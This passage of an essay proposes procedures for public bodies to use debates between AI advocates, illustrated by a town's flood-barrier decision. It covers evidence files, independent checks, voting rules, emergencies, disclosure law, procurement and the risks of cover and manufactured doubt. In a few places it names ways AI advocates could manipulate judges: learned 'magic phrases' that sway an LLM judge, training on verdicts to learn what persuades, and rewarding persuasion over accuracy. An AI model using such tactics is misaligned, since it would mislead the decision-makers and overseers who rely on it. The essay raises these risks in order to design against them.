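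Both advocates work from one evidence file, which holds the analysis, the storm records, the builders' quotes and anything else either submits by a deadline. Software checks that every quotation matches the file. If the moderator let the advocates search the internet during the hearing, one might find something important, but neither the opponent nor the staff would have time to check it. The hearing should therefore be postponed if a late document could change the result.

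Staff also label the main claims with the three types that *OmouAI* uses. "The records stop in 1990" is empirical, "severe storms will double by 2060" is predictive, and "the town should protect people where they live" is normative. Members can see from the labels which disputes a check could settle now.

Each advocate writes a 500-word opening and a 300-word rebuttal, and both write each round at the same time. The members have 1,600 words to read, which takes about eight minutes. Full-length briefs would leave more room to explain a difficult point, but they would let an advocate gain by writing more, and few members would read them. Each advocate can put its calculations in an appendix for the staff.

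Cross-examination takes an hour. The advocates question each other first, and each can put its question to a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the earlier exchange. Members then send questions through the clerk, who removes the members' names and parties so that the advocates can't tailor their answers. Under questioning, the advocate for "no" has to estimate how much newer records would lower the damage estimate, and it answers 40%. Judges in one experiment were no more accurate when they could ask questions, which is a reason for the committee to skip this stage and only read the written debate, but those debates were about short stories and didn't depend on forecasts.

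The committee has set aside 100,000 for engineers to check three claims. Each advocate picks one, and the staff secretly pick the third, so that the advocates can't be careful only about the claims they expect to be checked. Random checks would be fairer but would usually miss a single fault. An advocate that has found a fault can send the engineers straight to it.

The advocate for "no" asks the staff to add the storms since 1990. This lowers the expected damage by 10%, so the barrier would prevent 135 million of damage instead of 150 million. The advocate for "yes" asks the staff to check its opponent's claim that maintenance costs will double, and they find no support for it. The staff choose the average damage per house, which turns out to be right.

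Each member then writes down, without discussion, the probability that the barrier would prevent at least 100 million of damage. The nine answers range from 55% to 95%, with a median of 80%. The members had agreed beforehand that a median of 70% would count as "yes". If they chose the rule afterwards, a chair who disliked the barrier could insist on 90%. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) treats the choice of such a rule as the key problem in using debate.

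Most committees would discuss the evidence before voting, but in experiments discussion made people more confident and no more accurate. Another alternative is to let an AI model decide, as Overcoming Bias' *LLM-judged policy debates* suggests for debates between people. A reader objected that debaters would learn "magic phrases" that sway the model. Voters also can't hold a model accountable for the decision.

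The members discuss what to do only after recording their estimates. If storm damage were 10% lower, relocation would prevent 117 million in damage and have a net benefit of 57 million, compared with 35 million for the barrier. Members may still prefer the barrier because it lets people keep their homes. They vote on the choice in public, under their own names.

The committee publishes the debate and a record in the three parts that Kantrowitz's task force proposed. Step 23, the storm forecast, goes under contested statements with a finding, and the number of storms in 2060 goes under points nobody could settle. The committee should warn in the record that uncontested steps may still contain faults. Any member can add a dissent. A single agreed summary would be easier to read, but it would hide how unsure some members were, as the early advice on masks did.

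Before the hearing, each advocate gives sealed probabilities for events that the town can observe regardless of its decision, such as a surge above three metres within five years. Five years later, an auditor scores these forecasts against what happened and checks whether the engineers' corrections to the advocates' statements held up. If the ministry instead rated vendors by how many debates their models won, it would reward persuasion.

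### Public hearings, ministerial briefings and emergencies

Ministers often have days to decide, and in an emergency they may have less than an hour. The debate then has to leave out parts of the full procedure.

| | Public committee hearing | Confidential ministerial briefing | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks | Two or three days | Less than an hour |
| Format | Full debate | One critique and one reply | One critique |
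| Independent checks | Three, by engineers | One, by the ministry's analysts | Only current readings |
| Record | Public at once | Sealed until after the decision | Public within days |
| Main danger | Members perform for their voters | The minister ignores the debate and nobody finds out | The debate delays an urgent order |

In a confidential debate, a minister can admit that she doesn't understand a storm forecast, and the file can include a builder's secret price. But she may be the only judge, so no colleague's vote can offset her mistakes. An official outside her office should choose the critic and keep the record. The minister should write down her own estimate before her staff tell her what they think.

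Some emergencies don't need a debate. Suppose a storm may flood 400 houses before dawn. Evacuating them would cost 1 million, and failing to evacuate before a flood would do harm that the town values at 50 million. The mayor should therefore order an evacuation if the chance of a flood is above 2%. If one adviser puts the chance at 10% and another at 30%, their disagreement doesn't change the decision. The town can set the threshold in advance by debating, before any storm is forecast, how to value the harm.

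Governments under pressure tend to either dismiss expert advice or conspicuously defer to it. Moore and MacKenzie argue that both responses deny legitimate disagreement and uncertainty, and want institutions to ensure that diverse perspectives are heard. Institutions can respond to disagreement fairly quickly. In late 2020 an American advisory committee proposed vaccinating essential workers before older people, although official data suggested that this would lead to thousands more deaths. After public criticism, the committee moved people aged 75 and over further up the list within weeks.

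### Legal rules and contracts

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which exposed how the Energy Department had chosen its climate group, probably wouldn't cover a debate between two AI systems. It applies to groups that advise the executive branch, and software isn't a member of a group in any ordinary sense. It also doesn't cover a congressional committee's own hearings or groups made up entirely of federal employees. If an agency asked a panel of outside citizens or experts to judge the debate and advise it, the act probably would apply. The agency would then need to balance the panel and normally announce meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government that wants balance between the AI advocates has to write its own rule.

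Disclosure laws can apply to an official's conversations with a chatbot. In March 2025 the British government released the technology secretary's ChatGPT prompts to the magazine New Scientist under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets departments withhold material about policy they are still forming if the public interest favours secrecy, but once they have made the decision, this exemption no longer covers the statistics that informed it. A ministry should therefore keep the evidence file separate from the minister's private comments, so that it can publish the file without a dispute over the comments.

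Procurement rules already allow a government to hire more than one vendor. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to write AI contracts that avoid dependence on a single vendor. European Union rules let a public body divide a contract into lots and limit how many one bidder can win, so a ministry could buy its two advocates as separate lots. The contract should require each vendor to name its underlying model and keep it unchanged during the hearing. It should also forbid training on the members' verdicts, because that could teach a model what persuades them.

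AlgorithmWatch's guidelines have no legal force, but a ministry can adopt them at once. Helming and Marsh want one named person to answer for how a chatbot influenced a piece of work, and a second person to check the work. The first keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted or doubted, and which other framings they considered. If the record shows no sign that the chatbot's contribution was challenged, the checker sends the work back. For the flood barrier, the committee's clerk could be the named person. Helming and Marsh also advise teams to treat similar answers from several people's chatbots as a shared influence, which is a useful warning for the assembly Špecián imagines.

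### Cover, manufactured doubt and lost time

A government that has already made a decision could hold a debate to make the decision look considered. Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2023), in *Bespoke scapegoats*, studied six countries during the pandemic, five of which set up temporary scientific bodies. They argue that governments use such bodies as an excuse for unpopular policies and as a scapegoat for failures. A government can choose members who agree with it, and dissolve the body if they become inconvenient. The case studies can't rule out a simpler motive, such as wanting advice quickly. But governments would be more tempted to use AI advocates this way, because AI advocates can't resign in protest.

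Koppl and colleagues recommend that the legislature vet the members of such bodies. It could also approve the moderator and the advocates. A government with a majority would then be vetting its own choices, so the opposition should have to agree too. Before the debate, the minister should state publicly which findings would change her decision. If she can't name any, there is no reason to hold the debate. She could still ignore such a finding, but the public would know that she had.

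Debate can also create doubt where experts agree. Levie worries that Pamuk's proposals could give legitimacy to extreme views. Pamuk replies that when scientists disagree openly, people also see the limits of that disagreement, because they don't see scientists arguing that vaccines are ineffective. She adds that people may find false claims more credible if nobody exposes them on a respectable platform. The COVID-19 experiment partly supports her, since even sceptical judges became more accurate after a debate. But in the mock trials, an opposing expert often made jurors doubt sound research too.

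Pamuk's first reply doesn't carry over to AI advocates. If an organiser can't find a scientist to argue that vaccines are ineffective, the public learns something from that. But an AI model may well argue it on request, as fluently as the opposite. A moderator should therefore refuse to hold a debate on a factual claim unless qualified people dispute it, and should tell members how many do. This rule could wrongly exclude a lone expert who is right, so anyone turned away should be able to submit evidence for the engineers to check. Where experts agree on the facts, the committee can still debate what to do about them.

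The last objection is that debates take too long. If the barrier would prevent 150 million of damage over fifty years, each year of delay costs 3 million on average, and six weeks cost about 350,000. The engineers' checks add another 100,000. By the original estimates, relocation is worth 20 million more than the barrier. Leaving aside the members' own time, the debate therefore pays for itself if it raises the chance of choosing the better option by a little over two percentage points. If the two options differed by only 1 million, covering the cost of the checks alone would require a gain of ten points, about as large as debate's advantage over a single adviser in the experiments with human judges.
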